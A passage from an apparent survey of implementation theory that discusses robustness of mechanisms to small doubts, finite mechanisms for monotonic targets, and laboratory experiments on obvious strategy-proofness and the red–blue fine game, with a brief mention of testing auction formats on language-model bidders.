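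Refusing is therefore no longer dominated, and it becomes an undominated equilibrium for the seller to ask for 6 and the buyer to refuse 8. The item then sells for 6 even when it is worth 10. This happens even if the chance is one in a million, because accepting and refusing 8 give the buyer the same payoff whenever the seller asks for 6, so any doubt can break the tie.

Chung and Ely prove that no other mechanism avoids this problem. They require a mechanism to give the right outcome in every undominated equilibrium that can arise as the players' doubts shrink to zero. If players have strict preferences, a mechanism can do this only for Maskin monotonic functions. The result also holds when players are indifferent about matters that concern only others, such as someone else's tax, provided they are indifferent in every state.

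The objection applies directly to the mechanisms of Palfrey and Srivastava and of Jackson and colleagues. It also affects Abreu and Matsushima's exact mechanism, because that mechanism's outcome under iterated weak deletion is also its only undominated Nash equilibrium outcome, as Chen and colleagues point out in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*. Kunimoto and Tercieux, in *Implementation with near complete information*, extend the objection to mechanisms in which players move in turn and plan rationally for every situation that could arise. In the sale, letting the seller name a price first does not solve the problem, because a buyer who did not expect a price of 8 might take it as a sign that the item is worth only 7.

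The objection does not affect mechanisms that rely on strict dominance, including the virtual mechanism, rationalizable implementation and the mechanism with a preference for honesty. If one message is worse than another by a fixed amount, a small enough doubt cannot change which is better.

One reply is that the buyer in the example is unsure of their own preferences. Chung and Ely show that if players always know their own preferences, and are unsure only about what others want or know, every weakly dominated strategy remains dominated. This gives the energy mechanism some protection, because it uses weak dominance only in the first round and strict dominance afterwards. Dekel and Fudenberg justified this hybrid procedure for players with small doubts about one another's payoffs.

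But people often do not know their own preferences perfectly, especially when these depend on someone else's actions. Chung and Ely give the example of an employer whose future profit depends on how hard a worker tried. The employer's attitude to risk depends on that profit, so a mechanism based on weak dominance could in theory tie the worker's pay to it. If the employer suspects that the worker knows slightly more about the profit, the mechanism is no longer reliable.

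Kunimoto (2010), in *How robust is undominated Nash implementation?*, finds that the answer depends on how sure the designer is about the players' knowledge. If the designer is certain that the players have approximate common knowledge of the state, almost any correspondence can still be implemented. If the designer is only nearly certain, monotonicity is again necessary. In the sale, such a designer might be unable to rule out a rare case in which the seller knows that the item is worth 7 while the buyer is almost sure that it is worth 10.

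### Finite mechanisms for monotonic targets

Exact implementation doesn't require an infinite mechanism if the designer can use lotteries and payments. Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that, with these tools, a finite mechanism can exactly implement a social choice function in Nash equilibrium, including mixed equilibria, if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. Nobody makes or receives a payment in equilibrium, and the result still holds when there is slight uncertainty about the state.

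*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) proves the same equivalence for correlated equilibrium, again with payments and a finite mechanism. This guarantee is stronger than one for Nash equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. It is weaker than one for iterated strict deletion, which may leave strategies that no correlated equilibrium uses.

The 2025 mechanism asks each player to report everyone's preferences twice. The designer uses the part of each first report about the player's own preferences to challenge the second reports. In the monotonic version of the sale, suppose the seller claims in the second report that the item is worth 10, which calls for a sale at 8. If the buyer's first report gives a value of 7, this triggers a challenge. The designer then replaces the sale with something close to no sale, and the seller pays a large fine.

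Whenever a challenge occurs, the designer also assigns a small probability to lotteries that depend on each player's report of their own preferences. Players who expect a challenge therefore report their own preferences honestly. Someone who makes a false second report can then expect a challenge, so they would do better to tell the truth. The hardest case is a buyer who lies about the value in their second report, because only the buyer's preferences can expose the lie. The designer therefore compares that report with what the seller said about the buyer, and small fines give the seller a reason to report accurately.

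Players don't need to work this out in advance. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that if players move towards strategies they regret not having used, their long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In the 2025 paper's simulations of trade between a buyer and a seller, players who learned this way reached the target without knowing each other's preferences.

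*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) gives a simple mechanism in which two players move in turn, choosing from a continuous range of strategies. Every equilibrium that is rational at each step leads to a particular compromise. The paper notes that existing criticisms of such mechanisms for relying on complete information do not strictly apply when strategies are continuous.

In the table below, "small doubts" means that players are almost certain of the state but may be slightly wrong, even about their own preferences.

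| Assumption about players | Exactly implementable targets | What the designer needs | Survives small doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated strict deletion | Strictly monotonic functions, with further conditions in some cases | Three or more players, lotteries, and in the general construction an infinite mechanism | Yes |
| Iterated weak deletion | Any function | Three or more players, lotteries, small fines, many rounds of reasoning | Only for monotonic targets |
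| Undominated Nash equilibrium | Almost any correspondence | Three or more players and no veto power, or an economy with divisible goods | Only for monotonic targets |
| Two rounds of strict deletion and a slight preference for honesty | Any function | Two or more players and a way to punish one without affecting the honest one | Yes |
| Nash or correlated equilibrium | Monotonic functions | Two or more players, lotteries, and payments that nobody makes in equilibrium | Yes for Nash equilibrium |

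## Testing whether players reason as the design assumes

The mechanisms in the earlier sections require very different amounts of reasoning. A bidder in a second-price auction has to recognise one dominant bid, while Alice and Bob have to follow 201 rounds of deletion before theory predicts honest reports throughout the virtual energy mechanism. Experimenters have paid volunteers to play both kinds of game, and in both, many people do not do what the theory predicts.

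### Dominant strategies that people miss

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and each bidder decides when to quit. Quitting when the price reaches one's own value is as good a plan as bidding one's own value in a second-price sealed-bid auction. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes a 1987 experiment by John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin that randomly assigned people to one of the two formats. According to the paper, those who submitted sealed bids mostly bid more than theory predicts.

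People still make such mistakes when the stakes are higher. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, cites two studies of real clearinghouses that match applicants with places. Ranking the places honestly was each applicant's dominant strategy, but some applicants submitted false rankings.

People seem to play honestly less often when a dominant-strategy mechanism also has bad Nash equilibria. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared two strategy-proof mechanisms, one with many Nash equilibria and the other with only one. Subjects played their dominant strategies clearly more often when there was a single equilibrium. This supports the case for secure implementation, which requires every Nash equilibrium to give the target outcome.

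The comparison does not show why people did better. If the honest profile is the only equilibrium, any lie lowers the liar's payoff when the others are honest. In a mechanism with other equilibria, a lie may leave the liar's payoff unchanged, as when a losing bidder bids slightly too little. Some subjects may therefore have understood the mechanism and lied because it made no difference to them, and others may have had no losses to learn from.

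### Obvious dominance

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li 2017) explains the difference between the two auction formats by the kind of reasoning they require. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the first point where it and any alternative call for different actions, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best.

Suppose you value an item at $10 in an ascending auction. Quitting gives you nothing at any price. While the price is below $10, staying in with a plan to quit at $10 gives you nothing at worst. Above $10, staying in can only lose you money. The right choice is therefore obvious at every price.

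In the sealed-bid auction, bidding $10 is at least as good as bidding $11, but to see this you have to go through the possible rival bids one by one and notice that whenever $11 wins at a low price, $10 wins at the same price. If you compare only the best result of bidding $11, which is winning at a very low price, with the worst result of bidding $10, which is losing, $11 looks tempting. Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person could recognise as weakly dominant without case-by-case reasoning, knowing only which outcomes each strategy might lead to.

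Requiring obvious dominance leaves a designer with fewer mechanisms to choose from. Li shows that when each person either wins or does not and money can change hands, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a generalised ascending auction. With three or more people, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can implement top trading cycles, a standard method for exchanging houses among their owners.

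Li's experiment compared three pairs of mechanisms. The two mechanisms in each pair implemented the same rule in dominant strategies, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, subjects played the dominant strategy significantly more often under the obviously strategy-proof mechanism. The gap remained after they had played each mechanism five times with feedback.

In one pair of games, four subjects divided four objects among themselves, with priority set at random. Each subject knew their own priority score, from 1 to 10, but not the others'. In one version they submitted ranked lists, and in the other they took turns picking from the remaining objects. According to Zhang's summary, 64% of the list games and 93% of the turn-taking games produced the dominant-strategy outcome. The most common mistake in the lists was swapping one's two favourite objects.

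These pairs show that two mechanisms with the same dominant-strategy outcomes can perform very differently. But an ascending auction also differs from a sealed-bid one in ways unrelated to Li's definition. It breaks one decision into many small ones, and it may let bidders see when their rivals drop out.

### Comparing neighbouring strategies

Zhang proposes that people can also find a dominant strategy by comparing it with similar ones. Suppose you value an item at $3.50, bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, and nobody wins if the highest bids tie. The dominant bid is $4. Comparing it with $7 means checking rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, while comparing it with $5 means checking only a rival bid of $4, where the $5 bid wins at a loss. From any other bid, moving one dollar towards $4 is an improvement, so a series of one-case comparisons leads to the dominant bid.

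Zhang calls a mechanism local improvement solvable if such steps always end at a dominant strategy, whatever the starting point. This property depends on which strategies count as neighbours, and it can hold where obvious dominance fails. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is not obviously dominant, because it may yield only 10 while picking 0 may yield 200. But raising their number by one always raises a player's payoff by one, so players can easily reach 10 by comparing adjacent numbers.

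In Sudoku, by contrast, entering the correct solution is obviously dominant because there is only one and there are no other players. But if two cells are wrong, correcting only one still leaves the puzzle failed, so local steps do not lead to the solution.

Zhang predicts that people will play dominant strategies more often when a mechanism draws attention to comparisons between neighbours. The best evidence comes from Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), whose experiment repeated Li's auctions and added intermediate versions. In one of these, the passive clock, subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising price resolve the auction. The passive clock had the same rules and incentives as the sealed-bid auction, so it was not obviously strategy-proof either.

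| Change to the auction | Share of the total improvement |
|---|---|
| Show a rising clock after sealed bids | about half |
| Let bidders quit while the clock runs | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Also show bidders when rivals quit | almost 40% |

About half of the improvement therefore came without obvious dominance. Zhang attributes it to the comparison between each price and the next, but subjects may also have learned from the results of their own bids. Bidding improved about one round later with the passive clock than with the live clock, which fits both explanations. Neither Li's theory nor Zhang's explains the effect of seeing rivals quit, since that information should not matter to bidders who know their own values.

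Bó and Hakimov (2024) tested a similar change in the allocation of objects. In their intermediate version, each subject picks an object from a menu and keeps it unless the mechanism rejects the pick. After a rejection, the subject picks again from a smaller menu. The table gives the percentage of truthful play.

| Rule | Submit a list | Pick from menus | Obviously strategy-proof version |
|---|---|---|---|
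| Taking turns in a priority order | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, where an obviously strategy-proof version exists | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, where none exists | 35% | 55% | none |

The improvement from 72% to 75% was not significant, although subjects received objects they liked better. The obviously strategy-proof versions raised truthful play further but did not give subjects better objects than the menus did. The percentage of dominant play can therefore be a misleading measure for a designer whose target is an outcome. Zhang also treats the menu results for top trading cycles as partial evidence, because truthful picking there is an equilibrium strategy but not a dominant one.

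Some results go against these explanations. In a rationing experiment, an obviously strategy-proof procedure in which players made one small comparison at a time reached the right allocation no more often than direct reports did. The experimenters blamed mistakes that built up over many moves. Zhang's theory does not explain why people in sealed-bid auctions overbid more often than they underbid. Zhang has proposed an experiment to test the theory but has not yet run it.

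### The dispute over many steps

The standard test of longer chains of reasoning is the red–blue game, which pays each player 480 if both choose red and 240 if both choose blue. The designer wants both to choose blue. If the game is split into six or more pieces and the earliest red is fined 90, Abreu and Matsushima's proof implies that both players will choose blue in every piece.

Glazer and Rosenthal accepted the proof but suspected that players would "abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point", the outcome that stands out, which here is both players choosing red. Abreu and Matsushima replied that their instinct was that the mechanism would do reasonably well. They added that a designer could explain the mechanism to the players or raise the fine.

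Abreu and Matsushima disagreed with Glazer and Rosenthal mainly about what happens when the fine stays the same and the number of pieces grows. Abreu and Matsushima thought more pieces make the fine more powerful, while Glazer and Rosenthal thought they weaken the mechanism because players need more rounds of reasoning. Neither side had any data.

### Four, eight and twelve pieces

Sefton and Yavaş ran the experiment in 1993 with sequences of 4, 8 and 12 choices and a fine of 90. The 30 subjects in each session played one practice round and 14 rounds for money, with a new anonymous opponent each time. In a preliminary test without pieces or fines, 22 of 24 choices were red.

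Sefton and Yavaş deliberately set the fine at 90, which is too small to make blue the safer choice by itself. If the game has one piece and the other player is equally likely to choose either colour, red earns 150 on average after the fine and blue earns 120. Any success would therefore have to come from splitting the game.

| | 4 pieces | 8 pieces | 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does theory predict only all-blue play? | no | yes | yes |
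| Sequences with at least one blue choice | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| All-blue sequences late in the session | 29 of 30 in the last round | very few | very few |

In the last seven rounds of the two longer games, only about one sequence in thirty was entirely blue. Nearly all subjects began with blue, then switched to red and stayed there. They made about three or four blue choices before switching, whatever the length of the sequence, and the small differences between sessions were not significant. The proportion of blue choices therefore fell as the number of pieces rose, as Glazer and Rosenthal would have expected.

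The payoffs help explain why subjects stopped choosing blue. In the eight-piece game, two players who each choose blue four times and then red earn 270 each after paying the fine, while two who choose blue throughout earn 240 each. If one player expects the other to switch to red after four blues, the best reply is to switch after five, which earns 300. Choosing blue throughout earns only 120. It is therefore a good choice only for someone who expects the other player to keep choosing blue almost to the end.

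The same arithmetic may explain why the four-piece game ended in blue even though theory did not require it. In that game, a player does best by switching to red at the same position as the other player. A player who switches one position too late loses 30, while one who switches one position too early loses 60. Subjects unsure of their opponents therefore had a reason to add another blue choice, and with only four positions they soon had none left for red.

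Sefton and Yavaş have strong evidence that their subjects did not carry out eight or twelve rounds of deletion, but weaker evidence about why. They ran only one session for each length, so differences between the groups of subjects could have affected the comparison. They also did not test a version with the 100 pieces that both sides of the dispute had discussed, or Abreu and Matsushima's suggestion of explaining the mechanism. They left out an explanation partly because subjects might have followed it just to please the experimenter. They also point out that an explanation works only if each player believes that the others accept it too.

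### A target that players also prefer

The first game is a hard test because the designer wants an outcome that is worse for both players. In 1994, Sefton and Yavaş ran a second experiment with 90 new subjects and a game in which both players do better with blue, but red is safer for a player unsure what the other will do. In earlier experiments with this game, people usually ended up with red. A fine of 160 made all-blue play the only prediction with 8 or 12 pieces, but not with 4.

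With 4 pieces, 43% of sequences over the 14 rounds were all blue. With 8 pieces, 11 of the 30 subjects chose all blue in the first round, but nobody did in the last round. With 12 pieces, 38% of sequences were all blue, with little change over time.

Increasing the number of pieces from 8 to 12 thus helped, as Abreu and Matsushima's argument suggests, but the mechanism still did no better than the four-piece version, for which the theory does not predict the target outcome. Whether the players also want the target seems to matter. If they do, a designer could truthfully tell them that the fine will help them earn more even though they will never have to pay it, which would not be true in the first game.

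### Moving in turn, and learning over time

In Glazer and Perry's version of the mechanism, players move in turn, and the last to choose red pays a fine. They argued that people would find it easier to understand than the simultaneous version. Katok and colleagues compared the two by running five sessions of each, with 16 or 18 subjects per session.

The experiment used ten pieces, a fine of 50, and payoffs of 200 if both players chose red and 100 if both chose blue. A red pair was therefore worth only 20 per piece. Subjects had to pass a quiz on the rules, then played three practice rounds and 14 paid ones, facing a different opponent in almost every round.

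| | Simultaneous | In turn |
|---|---|---|
| Undominated strategies | 95% | 98% (second movers only) |
| Games with the predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| First paid round | 0% | 7% |
| Last round | 30% | 18% |
| Blue choices in the last seven rounds | 75% | 58% |

Subjects clearly avoided dominated strategies, but this is easy because half of the 1,024 possible sequences in the simultaneous game are undominated. The predicted outcome requires both players to choose blue ten times.

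The simultaneous version did better on most measures than the version in which subjects moved in turn, although only the difference in late blue choices came near statistical significance, at the 10% level. In both versions, subjects seemed to work through only a few steps, starting from the beginning of the sequence in the simultaneous game and from the end when they moved in turn.

Unlike most of Sefton and Yavaş's subjects, these players kept moving towards the target. In the simultaneous game they began with three or four blue choices on average, and by the last round they chose mostly blue. But groups varied greatly. In the last seven rounds, the predicted outcome occurred in 59% of games in one simultaneous session and in no games in two others. Katok and colleagues therefore show that experience can help, but 14 paid rounds are too few to tell whether every group would eventually reach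 the predicted outcome.

Other experiments that Katok and colleagues cite found a similar limit on reasoning. In ordinary games presented as tables, people mostly followed the prediction when it took one or two rounds of deletion, but much less often when it took three. In a game where both players preferred the target, repeating the mechanism with the same partner worked better than changing partners. But repeated play with one partner is a different game, in which choosing red first is no longer necessarily dominated.

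### Simulated players who learn from regret

If people learn instead of reasoning ahead, a designer may prefer a mechanism that guides learners to the target quickly. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* tests this with simulated players who use regret matching. After each round, a player calculates, for each of their other messages, how much more they would have earned on average by always sending it, given what the other player did. This difference is their regret for that message. They then choose their next message at random, giving more weight to messages with larger regrets and none to messages that would not have earned them more.

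In the simulation, a buyer values a good at 12 or 20, and a seller's cost is 2 or 8. The target is a sale at 6 if the value is 12 and the cost is 2, and at 10 otherwise. The simulated case has a value of 12 and a cost of 8, so the target price is 10.

Suppose the seller's cost is 8 but the reported cost is 2. The price would then be 6, and the seller would lose 2. The seller can challenge the report and sell half a unit for 3 instead, losing only 1. A seller whose cost was 2 would not challenge, because the full sale would gain 4 and the half unit only 2. The players start by sending messages at random.

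| Mechanism | Rounds before play settles on the target |
|---|---|
| The 2025 mechanism for correlated equilibrium | about 200 |
| Chen and colleagues' 2022 mechanism for Nash equilibrium | usually 2,500 or more |
| A virtual variant of the 2022 mechanism | about 5,000 |

The two slower mechanisms also led to much larger payments along the way. In the virtual variant, lotteries based on players' reports of their own types always have a small chance of deciding the outcome, so the payments never stop.

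The virtual variant is loosely modeled on Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 mechanism but omits the long lists of reports that are its main feature. The 2025 paper only conjectures that the original would be even slower. The conjecture is reasonable because, with four possible states, a list of just 12 reports can take more than 16 million forms, and a regret-matching player would have to keep track of all of them.

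The simulation covers one buyer, one seller and one of the four possible cases, and the players repeat the same sale hundreds of times with unchanged values. Each player must be able to calculate what the messages they didn't send would have earned. A designer could reasonably use the results to choose between mechanisms for a market where the same parties trade every day. The results are little help in predicting what happens in a one-time sale or how quickly people would learn.

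### Checks a designer can run

Before recruiting anybody, a designer can work out what the mechanism guarantees if players stop after a few rounds of deletion. In the virtual energy mechanism, four rounds settle only three of the 200 positions. The authority would use one of these three less than 2% of the time, so the players could still report almost anything in the positions it usually uses. By contrast, deletion in the court's mechanism for assessing damages finishes after two rounds.

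A larger fine can shorten the chain. In the red–blue game, a fine just over 120 allows four pieces and one just over 240 allows two. Sefton and Yavaş found that people would make three or four blue choices, which suggests that a designer should use a larger fine, if possible, instead of adding pieces. But they warn that a fine that works for a given number of pieces may stop working with more.

The designer should also calculate what the predicted strategy earns against players who stop early. If it does badly, as all-blue play does in the eight-piece game, even players who understand the whole argument have a reason not to follow it.

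Designers can compare formats cheaply by testing them on language models. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested sealed-bid and ascending clock auctions and found that the formats ranked in the same order for the models as for human bidders. One of its treatments keeps the rules of the second-price auction but describes each bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out of a rising clock. A designer cannot infer from the matching order how many people will make mistakes.

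A pilot with people should include a version without the mechanism, so that the designer can tell how much of the result comes from the rules. It should change one feature at a time, as the clock experiments did, and use several separate groups, because Katok and colleagues' sessions differed widely. If people will use the mechanism only once, the first paid round is the relevant one. In the simultaneous red–blue game, none of the 43 pairs reached the target in that round.

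The designer can also test explanations, but an accurate explanation does not always help. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) told bidders in a second-price auction that their rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid decided only whether they bought at that price. Zhang reports that this made no difference to how people bid in auctions with five bidders, although a similar description helped people vote honestly under a median rule.
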